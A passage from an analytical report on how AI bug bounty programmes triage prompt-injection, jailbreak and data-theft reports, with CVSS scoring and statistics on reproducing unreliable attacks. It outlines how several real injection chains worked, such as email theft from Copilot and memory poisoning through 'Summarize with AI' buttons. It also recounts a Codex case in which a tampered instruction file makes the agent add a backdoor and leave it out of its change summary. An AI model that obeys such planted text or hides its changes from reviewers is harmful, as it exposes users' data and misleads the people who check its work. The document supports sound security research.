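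With ordinary software, staff can often find out which sense applies because somebody wrote down what the program should do, or at least wrote the instructions it follows. Piao and colleagues contrast such instructions with the probabilistic rules that an AI system learns from large amounts of data. No document lists the correct reply to every possible prompt, so an engineer who reads a strange answer from a chatbot can't look up whether the model should have given it.

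Companies do write partial specifications, such as the hardware shop's rule against explaining how to make a poisonous gas. When the shop's assistant broke that rule, the behaviour was certainly not intended. The shop could honestly call it expected only because everyone knows that people can talk chatbots out of their instructions. Amazon admits something similar in its policy, which describes model content as "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering". That warning is realistic, but the susceptibility is still a weakness even though Amazon knows about it.

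Skyscanner's word "acceptable" is vaguer still. It might mean that the company is content with the behaviour or that it has decided to tolerate it. Researchers can't tell from the phrase which replies the company would find unacceptable.

Surprise is also a poor test of which flaws should qualify. Microsoft, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, describes one kind of attack as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. An attack becomes less surprising as researchers publish more about it, so if staff took "unexpected" literally, a flaw would stop qualifying once it became well known, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

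A claim that behaviour is expected is much easier to check when it concerns permissions. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* directs reports about users who reach features or data "beyond authorized permissions" to the company's security bounty. Ordinary software usually sets those permissions, and staff can look them up to check whether an agent was allowed to open a file or send a message. They have far less to check against when a model writes a paragraph.

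### The risks that users and developers own

Some of the responsibility belongs to the people who use these products, because nobody could sell a tool that runs code if makers had to prevent every misuse. A developer can know whether they will use Anthropic's SDK on a private laptop or behind a public web page, but Anthropic cannot. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, on the open internet. flyingpenguin, although strongly critical of Anthropic, concedes that LangFlow is meant for local use and that the owners of those copies had set them up badly. LangChain told OX that the author of an application must check input from untrusted sources.

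This argument is strongest when the person who bears the risk knows about it and can avoid it. A user who types a jailbreak meets both conditions, as does a developer who reads a clear warning and publishes the settings page anyway. The makers of Upsonic, a toolkit for building agents, responded to OX by adding a warning that appears before anyone uses the risky function. Windsurf's users met neither condition because the tool gave them no warning and no chance to refuse.

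Companies also argue that an attacker who is already inside a system can do anything, so one more method of attack makes no difference. The newsletter practiceoverflow describes such a dispute over Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Security researchers at Nvidia showed that a malicious software package could rewrite an instruction file that Codex trusts. Codex would then add a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, and leave it out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI reportedly answered in August 2025 that a malicious package can already do anything when it runs, so the attack did not significantly raise the risk. The newsletter is a secondary source, and its details should be treated with caution. It reports that Windsurf had fixed its flaw, but OX told Muncaster in May 2026 that the flaw was still unpatched.

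If the account is right, OpenAI's answer follows the same logic as Chrome's threat model and is correct about the developer's own computer. It is less persuasive about the colleagues who review the code. They may work on other machines and never have installed the package, and they rely on the agent's summary to decide what to check. The attacker could have added a backdoor without Codex, but would not have had the agent's help in hiding it from the reviewers.

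## The reason that no harm has been shown

A company may agree that its AI did something nobody intended but refuse to pay because the reporter has not shown that this would harm anyone. This was the most common reason in the study by Piao and colleagues, though only by one mention. It covers at least four different claims, some easier to defend than others.

### Four versions of the claim

Google and Microsoft consider whether an attack affects anyone other than the person who carries it out. A user who persuades a chatbot to insult them, for example, harms nobody else. Google rejects jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session, and Microsoft usually rejects prompt injections that affect only the attacker.

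Companies also claim that the chatbot adds nothing to what people can already do. Google's 2023 rules excluded harmful answers that are already online, as well as the use of an AI product to find flaws in open-source software, because free scanning tools could do that too. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce information anyone could find with a search engine. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but weaker for a long set of instructions, because a search engine returns scattered pages of uneven quality, while a model can combine them, adapt them to the user's situation and answer questions when something goes wrong. A company that relies on this argument also has to check it again with each release, because a new model may find software flaws that the free scanners of 2023 would have missed.

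Asana and Amazon require a particular kind of harm, an impact on security. According to Piao and colleagues, Amazon says that problems such as hallucinations may be only "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact". Amazon is treating such content as outside security, not claiming that it is harmless. Asana's phrase "no measurable security impact" could exclude more, since a harm that staff don't know how to measure would not qualify even if it were large.

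GitHub sometimes admits a risk and accepts it. A user who gets more Copilot usage than they paid for costs the company money, but GitHub treats this as a billing matter for its support staff. The report becomes eligible if the user consumed another organisation's allowance. In May 2026, GitHub also began giving company merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead it to change its code or documentation but show no significant security impact. CSO Online's *GitHub scales back bug bounties, reminds users security is their responsibility too* (2026) links the change to the growing volume of submissions.

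### Where the rule comes from

Security staff usually rank flaws by what an attacker could achieve with them, and did so for web pages long before chatbots. Cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws let an attacker run a script in another person's browser, on a site that the person trusts. The script can often read or change whatever the victim can. In self-XSS, the script runs only in the browser of the person who entered it. Bounty programmes commonly exclude self-XSS because the attacker gains control only of their own account. They may pay if the reporter also finds a way to make the script run in someone else's browser.

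A jailbreak in a user's own session resembles self-XSS, and an indirect prompt injection resembles ordinary XSS. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbroken model can write a fraudulent message or dangerous instructions that the user then uses against other people, whereas a script in someone's own browser rarely produces anything they can use elsewhere.

GitHub has similar rules for products without AI. Under its list of ineligible reports, someone who reports that GitHub is running software with a known flaw must show an actual effect, such as exposed private data. GitHub gives users of Codespaces, its online development machines, almost complete control over their own machines. It doesn't pay for reports of that control, but it does pay for reports of a way to get from one user's machine into another's.

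Companies now want more proof. In May 2026, GitHub told researchers, "Show us the impact, don't just describe it," and added that a report is incomplete if it only states what a flaw "could lead to". Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays a tenth of the full reward for an incomplete report, so its lowest award is now $100.

### Two AI flaws scored with CVSS

CVSS, the standard severity formula, shows how far this rule can go. In version 3.1, each answer about how the attack works and what it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability has a fixed number. If the effects stay within the system that has the flaw, the formula is:

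ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ISS is the combined loss. The other letters stand for the attack vector (where the attacker can attack from), attack complexity, the privileges the attacker needs, and user interaction (whether a victim has to do something). If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero.

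The table compares a jailbreak that only its author sees with an indirect prompt injection that reads a victim's email after the victim clicks on something. The jailbreak's author is assumed to need no special account.

| | Jailbreak | Email theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: 0.85 | Network: 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
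| User interaction (UI) | None: 0.85 | Required: 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C) | None: 0 | High: 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Availability (A) | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Impact | 0 | 3.60 |
| **Base score** | **0.0** | **6.5** |

The jailbreak is the easier attack, but it scores 0.0 because it has none of the impacts that CVSS measures. The score is the same whether the jailbreak produces a recipe for poisonous gas or a rude poem.

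An analyst could dispute the zero for integrity. The shop in the earlier example had told its assistant not to explain how to make the gas, and the jailbreak bypassed that instruction. If the analyst counted this as a small loss of integrity (0.22), the score would rise from 0.0 to 5.3. Most companies would probably reply that the jailbreak altered no stored data and changed nothing for other users. The formula can't settle this dispute because the analyst has to decide what counts as a loss before applying the formula.

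The email theft has the same CVSS settings as a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates that flaw 6.5, or "medium", under CVSS and "Critical" on Microsoft's own severity scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis, the security company that described the attack, called it critical while Microsoft called it medium, but Microsoft's record contains both ratings.

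Without the click, the same attack would score 7.5, which is "high". *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three related ways to steal data without a click, together called ReLeak.

Anthropic opened a public security bounty in May 2026 that pays according to CVSS, so these details matter to anyone who reports flaws to it. Such a bounty doesn't need a rule against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that affects only its author scores zero. The email theft would earn a medium reward, although Microsoft rates the same kind of flaw critical. Some companies, including Anthropic, have created separate severity scales for jailbreaks because CVSS can't rank them.

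### Google's price list for harm to others

Google has a more detailed way of deciding which AI flaws have a victim. It announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Google had extended its abuse bounty to AI two years earlier and had since paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws. The new rules apply when interaction with a language model or other generative AI is "an integral part" of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

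SecurityWeek lists the kinds of attack that qualify:

- changing a victim's account or data
- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- planting a convincing phishing page on a Google site, where other users will keep seeing it without a warning
- stealing a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it works
- manipulating a victim's AI environment in a way that lasts
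- extracting other data
- using paid or restricted features without authorisation
- causing a persistent denial of service

The reward also depends on the product. An attack that changes a victim's data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as the coding agent Jules. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either. Phishing and model theft earn up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. An exceptional report can raise the top reward to $30,000.

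Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks on their own, but attacks that use prompt injection can qualify. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, a news report on the launch, gives two examples. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. A researcher who has found a prompt injection therefore needs to show what it can do to someone else.

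Google's reason for excluding content problems is mainly about how to fix them, rather than whether they cause harm. "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format," the company wrote, and it asked people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Those reports should include the model, the context and other technical details, so that Google's safety staff can use them to diagnose the model's behaviour and plan long-term training for the whole model. A company could make the same argument about content that it considers very harmful.

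The list also shows that an attack can have a victim and still not qualify. Someone who uses a jailbroken Gemini to write a scam email may rob a stranger, and so may someone who plants a phishing page on a Google site. Only the phishing page qualifies, because the harm from the scam email happens elsewhere, after the text has left Google's product.

### Two outcomes at Microsoft

Microsoft had to apply its own version of this rule in two Copilot cases that became public in January 2026. In the first, a cybersecurity engineer named John Russell published four findings that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. TecnetOne, an IT company, describes them on its blog:

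- a direct prompt injection that revealed Copilot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the assistant
- an indirect prompt injection that did the same
- a way to upload forbidden types of file by disguising them as text
- a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox

Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised access or extra privileges. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs.

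Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could make Copilot stricter. It would be a strong reply to a company that called the behaviour an unavoidable limitation of language models. But Microsoft refused because no harm had been shown, and the comparison doesn't identify anyone whom the behaviour harmed. TecnetOne also cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. OWASP does not consider a leaked system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger arises if the prompt contains secrets, or if the company relies on it to enforce its security rules.

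The file upload is harder to judge because the purpose of the block isn't clear from the public accounts. Russell showed that the file got through and that Copilot could analyse it. If Microsoft blocks certain files only because Copilot handles them badly, a user who gets around the block has harmed nobody. If the block protects a shared system from malicious files, the bypass could be serious.

The second case was Reprompt, a flaw that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. Clicking a link in an email opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the Varonis researchers could then extract the user's name, location and details from their chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat. Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft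 fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*.

Russell and Varonis both got Copilot to follow instructions that it should have ignored, but Varonis also showed that one person could write the instructions and another could lose their data. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click*, a post on a personal blog, compares the two cases and accuses Microsoft of dismissing researchers and then being proved wrong. Given the difference between the cases, Reprompt doesn't prove Microsoft wrong, and Microsoft's decisions were consistent with its published rules. The rules may not have given Microsoft the best chance of learning about Reprompt early, though, since a company that closes reports about weak safeguards may miss what those reports have in common.

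Staff can also misapply a good rule. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's data to an attacker's account. He says Anthropic quickly closed the report as an out-of-scope model safety issue, then acknowledged within days that this kind of data theft was in scope. The attack had an obvious victim and affected confidentiality. Whoever closed the report seems to have classified it by the method, a prompt that misleads a model, before considering the result.

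### When harmless steps combine

The Microsoft 365 flaw that scored 6.5, which Varonis named SearchLeak, chained a prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes each of the three as "not all that concerning" alone. Together, they let an attacker steal emails, security codes and confidential files with one click. A researcher who had found only the prompt injection might have had no harm to show.

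Varonis found another chain, CoSnitch, by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft's refusal to pay for reports of Copilot's hidden instructions alone is usually fair, but CoSnitch shows that what an assistant reveals about itself can help an attacker find a way to steal data.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* uses the software developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" to explain why such combinations are common. An assistant has the trifecta if it can read private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can send information out. An attacker can then plant instructions in the content that make the assistant send out the data. If the assistant lacks any one of these abilities, the same injection may only spoil an answer.

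The harm therefore depends as much on the assistant's tools as on the injection. Suppose a company closes a report in March because its assistant can only summarise web pages, then gives the assistant access to email in June. The same injection can now be dangerous, but the report is still closed and its author has no reason to send it again.

Companies can reply that they do pay for the complete chain. Microsoft, for instance, excludes certain web redirects "unless combined with another vulnerability", and GitHub makes a similar exception for prompt injections. Paying for each separate step would be expensive, because almost every product has weaknesses that might contribute to some future attack, and most never will. That is a good reason not to pay for each step, but it does little to justify forgetting the reports, since a company knows its plans and could check old injections against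 an assistant before giving it new tools.

### How to prove harm without causing it

Researchers have to show that a vulnerability affects other people, but bounty rules forbid them to test it on anyone else. In its abuse rules, Google tells them to "only ever target your own accounts" and never to try to reach anyone else's data. Microsoft asks them to set up a test account.

For data theft, a researcher can easily solve this problem by opening two accounts, using one as the attacker and the other as the victim, and showing that data moved between them. This is enough to prove that the boundary between accounts failed. It doesn't show how many people an attacker could reach, but the company can estimate that from its own records.

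Google's abuse rules also allow it to pay for reports of harm that has not happened, provided that staff can describe how it would happen. Staff rate the possible impact of an attack and its probability separately. The impact rating covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of people at risk. The probability rating covers what the attacker would need first, such as a victim's account number, and whether the victim would notice. A high-impact attack earns $1,337 even if its probability is low, and up to $13,337 if its probability is high.

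Test accounts are much less useful for demonstrating harm outside the product. Nobody can responsibly make a poisonous gas to prove that a chatbot's instructions work. A researcher might ask a chemist to check the instructions, but the bounty programme's triage staff would then need a chemist too. The more dangerous the content, the less acceptable it is to demonstrate the harm, so a strict demand for proof works worst in the most serious cases.

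Some attacks also do harm that their victims never notice. Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one gave the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. No private data leaves the victim's account, and the victim may just get slightly worse advice about health or money for months. A researcher with two accounts could show that the instruction remained in the assistant's memory, but could hardly show that it had harmed anyone. Google's category for lasting manipulation is useful for such attacks because it counts the change to the victim's assistant as the harm and doesn't require a financial loss.

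### The incidents that policies leave out

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that journalists, researchers and users submit. They took 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies in their study. Content safety problems made up 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities.

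Individual companies show the same mismatch. OpenAI appeared in 26% of the misinformation incidents but put such problems out of scope. Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's policies gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misclassify them). Those two problems made up less than 10% of the incidents.

The gap between 41% and 5% is easy to misread because the first figure is a share of incidents and the second is a share of all 264 companies, including the 96 that had no channel for any kind of report. Five per cent is about 13 companies, and if they are all among the 48 that mention AI flaws, more than a quarter of those 48 accept reports of content problems. The true share of content problems could also be much lower than 41%, because the database depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists are likely to write about a chatbot that spreads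 political falsehoods, while a company may quietly fix a data leak or never notice the attacker.

Even an accurate count would not show that companies should pay bounties for these incidents. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The comparison only partly supports the companies, because a spell-checker doesn't write the message. A better argument for them is that some of these harms appear only across many answers. One job advertisement that a model aims at men proves little about discrimination, so a researcher may need hundreds of answers to show a pattern.

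Some companies have accepted that kind of evidence. Skyscanner gave researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, and Piao and colleagues found companies that in 2024 introduced rewards for reporting bias or the misuse of generated content. It is therefore possible to assess content problems in a bounty programme, although doing so takes different skills and more work than assessing a leaked address.

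Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least give people a dedicated way to report content problems, monitor how people use the products, and share the data with outside researchers. They don't ask companies to put content problems in scope. They consider OpenAI's published reports on malicious use a start. A company with data from reports and monitoring could check whether a type of jailbreak it had dismissed as harmless was being used in real fraud or abuse, which an outside researcher with two test accounts cannot find out.

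## The reason that the result cannot be reproduced

Five companies in the study by Piao and colleagues refuse AI reports that their staff cannot reproduce. Staff who give this reason followed the reporter's steps but didn't see the reported behaviour. They don't know whether there is a flaw, which is different from deciding that the behaviour is expected or harmless.

### Why staff try to repeat a report

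Anyone can send a bounty programme an invented report, and an honest reporter can misread what happened. Repeating the steps is usually the easiest way to rule out both. It also shows engineers what to fix, and they can run the same steps again to check that the fix worked.

Companies apply the rule to ordinary software too. Meta rejects reports of mobile app crashes that nobody can reproduce on an up-to-date operating system or a fairly recent device. Under its AI bounty rules of November 2024, Microsoft required a flaw to appear on the latest, fully patched version of the product and asked for clear steps in writing or on video.

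*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes how Google's staff struggled to reproduce reported AI problems. Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in a year. Sometimes staff could not repeat the behaviour even with a well-written report and a clear screen recording. They could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times".

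The programme worked despite these difficulties. About one in six of the AI reports led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole.

### Why the same prompt gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

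Suppose a model responding to a forbidden request gives a 90% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a helpful answer. At a temperature of 1, it starts to help in 10% of tries. This falls to 6% at a temperature of 0.8 and about 1% at 0.5, and at 0 the model always refuses. A researcher and a triager who use different temperatures can therefore honestly report different results.

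At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but on most commercial services it doesn't. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines, an AI company, which found that the main cause is the changing load on the servers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, the totals differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

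Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs and puts the overhead of removing this variation at about 34%. A company might accept that overhead so that its triage team could repeat its own tests, but those tests still wouldn't recreate the conditions on the day the reporter saw the flaw.

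The model may also have changed. Brown and Jaycox explain that closely related models can respond differently in ways that are hard to notice, and that further training can make a flaw disappear and later come back. Someone who tests a week after the reporter may be using a different model under the same name.

Sometimes a different model from the one a researcher is testing answers the request. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on its tests of the model, describes filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of prompt injection tests on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A researcher who reported these attacks as a flaw in Fable 5.1 would have blamed the wrong model, and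 staff who tested Fable 5.1 without the filters might not have been able to reproduce them.

Besides the user's latest message, a model also receives the developer's system prompt, the earlier conversation and, in some products, notes that the assistant has saved about the user. A triager with a new account has none of those notes. Attacks that build up over several messages are especially hard to repeat, because each reply depends partly on chance. If the model's first reply is different, the reporter's second message may no longer make sense.

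### How many tries staff need

If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
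| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If an attack works 1% of the time, staff who try it ten times have about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time. Even with 100 tries, that chance is 37%, so 100 failures in a row don't prove that the attack never works.

The same problem affects tests of a fix. If an attack fails 100 times in a row after engineers change the model, it may still work up to about 3% of the time. As a rough rule, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above 3/n, with 95% confidence. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. By this rule, similar attacks probably succeed less than 0.05% of the time, but Willison warns that the result guarantees nothing against a more sophisticated approach.

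More tries also mean more chances of a false success. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 tries will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the checker matters in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None of the first answers counted as harmful. They then sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models.

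A simple check for refusal phrases now found at least one apparent success for all 50 requests. A second check, in which another model also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found at least one for 25 of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The second check may also have made mistakes, since Nguyen and colleagues did not compare its results with human labels. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

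### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, sets a minimum success rate. If an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

OpenAI's 50% threshold is clearer than Meta's exclusion of problems that staff cannot "consistently" reproduce, because researchers can check their attack against a number before they report it. It also limits the work for staff, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. However, the announcement doesn't specify how many tries the success rate should be based on. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* also lists a general requirement that issues be consistently reproducible, and SecurityWeek mentions the same condition for the top reward of $7,500. A researcher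 whose attack works 55% of the time can't be sure that it meets both conditions.

Suppose staff try an attack ten times and require five successes. The chance of exactly k successes is:

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of ten. Adding the results for k = 5 to 10 gives the chance of passing. The table also shows a longer test that requires 50 successes in 100 tries.

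| True success rate | Passes with 10 tries | Passes with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten tries, an attack that exactly meets OpenAI's 50% threshold fails 38% of the time, while an attack with a true success rate of 40% passes almost as often. A hundred tries separate 40% from 60% well, but an attack at exactly 50% still has little better than an even chance of passing. Staff could reduce the unfairness by rejecting only results that are clearly too low. Four successes in ten would not qualify, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

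The threshold is harder to defend than the lack of a test procedure. An attacker whose attack works 5% of the time can send it to 1,000 users and expect about 50 successes, and the 950 failures do the attacker very little harm. Fewer than one in 10,000 ten-try tests of the same attack would produce five successes, so OpenAI's staff would almost certainly reject it. Anthropic's September card points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

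OpenAI has to limit the number of reports, and accepting any attack that worked even once would bring in a great many. But a better limit would depend on how many people an attacker could reach as well as how often the attack works. Google's abuse rules are closer to this because they rate impact and probability separately.

### How success rises with repeated attempts

Recent tests suggest that most attacks on leading models succeed well under 50% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The other figures in the table are from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which also includes Gray Swan's results for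 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows what the formula would predict if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
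| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because the single-attempt figures are averages over easy and hard cases. If an attack works 10% of the time in half of all situations and never in the others, its average success rate is 5%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker will have succeeded in about 50% of them, while the formula predicts 99%.

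Anthropic's September card reports 2,800 attempts to hijack Opus 5 as it operated a computer, spread evenly over 14 scenarios. Five attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was 0.18% overall but 2.5% in that scenario. Similarly, a researcher may have found the one situation in which an attack works, while the triager tests it in another where it never will. The triager then might reproduce the result by copying the researcher's setup, but not by making more attempts.

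The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show how strict OpenAI's threshold is. The attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, so at most about 6% of them could work half the time or more, if each attack counts equally. Gray Swan had chosen these attacks because they worked on many models.

"Attempts" in these tests may be different attacks, and in some tests the attacker is an AI system that learns from its failures, so the results do not measure how often one fixed prompt works. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This argument is good when someone attacks one company's agent 200 times, but weaker when someone sends one email to each of 200 people.

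The rates also depend heavily on the product. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. In the September card's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Triage staff should therefore test the product that people use, with its usual safeguards.

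Outsiders have less information about other companies' models. In a comparison of four developers' safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. Newer models seem to be getting harder to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test.

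### When the evidence is made up

Staff need to judge separately whether a result is repeatable and whether it is true. A chatbot may answer every request for the administrator's password with "admin123", even though the password is invented. A real data theft might work only once in a hundred tries.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's exclusions for hallucinated evidence are reasonable, because an attacker can't use a password that doesn't work. Microsoft's exclusion also covered a model that "supposedly" leaked its system prompt. But such exclusions apply only if the result is false, so staff have to check it first.

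The best evidence comes from outside the conversation. An email that an assistant claims to have sent should be in the recipient's inbox, and a program it claims to have run should have left a record on the company's servers. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, a program in the test environment checks whether the attack succeeded.

The system output that OpenAI's rules required as proof of a sandbox escape is weaker evidence because a model could invent it. The rules included an example of the sandbox's output, so a model could have learned it in training and repeated it without running anything. Staff would also need to check the server's records.

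Staff can check a supposed secret against the real one. Outside researchers can't, but they can ask the model for it again in several new conversations. Invented text usually varies, so a long passage that comes back word for word is more likely to be real, although the model may have memorised it from public sources.

To test for leaks between accounts, researchers can put a random string in one test account and try to extract it from another. A string of 16 lower-case letters and digits has about 8 × 10^24 possible values, so the model has practically no chance of guessing it.

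People can also mistake a harmless answer for a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A check for refusal phrases counted 96% of these attacks as successful, but a stricter check counted only 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed were only translations of the request back into English. A reporter who looked only for a refusal would have claimed a jailbreak in all of those cases.

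### Race conditions and an unreliable Copilot flaw

Security staff already accept reports of some ordinary software flaws that work only occasionally. One example is a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose the hardware shop's website checks that a gift card has €50 left, approves an order and then deducts the money. A customer who places two orders at almost the same moment may get both approved before the first deduction. This might work only once in fifty tries, but the shop still loses money. Linux developers treated Dirty COW, a race condition in the core of Linux that became public in 2016, as a serious vulnerability, even though an attacker might have to repeat the steps many times before they worked.

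CVSS also accounts for unreliable attacks. An analyst can set attack complexity to "high" if the attacker has to try repeatedly to win a race condition. For the email theft that scored 6.5 earlier, this would lower the attack complexity factor from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score to 5.3. The vulnerability would still be worth fixing, and it could still earn a reward under a bounty that pays by CVSS score.

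Race conditions are easier to confirm than flaws in a model, however. An engineer can read the code, find the gap between the check and the deduction, and add a pause there so that the attack works every time. Nobody can point to the line in a language model that made it follow a hidden instruction. But part of an indirect prompt injection depends on ordinary software, so staff can check whether an assistant has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" and can send information out without approval. If both are true, only the model's judgement protects the user, and one recorded attack that succeeded is enough to show that this judgement can fail.

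*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, a 2025 advisory from the security company Tenable, describes an attack of this kind. The name of a file in a software project could contain instructions that GitHub's coding assistant would follow. Tenable stated that the method "was not successful on every attempt", but still published the flaw with a severity of medium. The advisory lists the model and the versions of the operating system, code editor and assistant, but not how many attempts Tenable made or how many worked.

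Microsoft, which handled the report, asked for screenshots or a video, and Tenable sent a video in September 2025. In October, Microsoft decided that the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files. The unreliable results don't seem to have affected Microsoft's decision to reject the report.

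### What a good report records

A reporter should state the date, the product and the exact version of the model, and include the whole conversation. The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. Staff who read that an attack worked 3 times in 60 know to plan for far more than ten tries, which they can't learn from a video of one success. The report should also explain what counted as a success, because Nguyen and colleagues found that two checkers can disagree completely about the same attack.

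Outsiders can collect only some of this information:

| Detail | What an outside researcher can usually record |
|---|---|
| Attempts and successes | All of them, within the programme's limits on testing |
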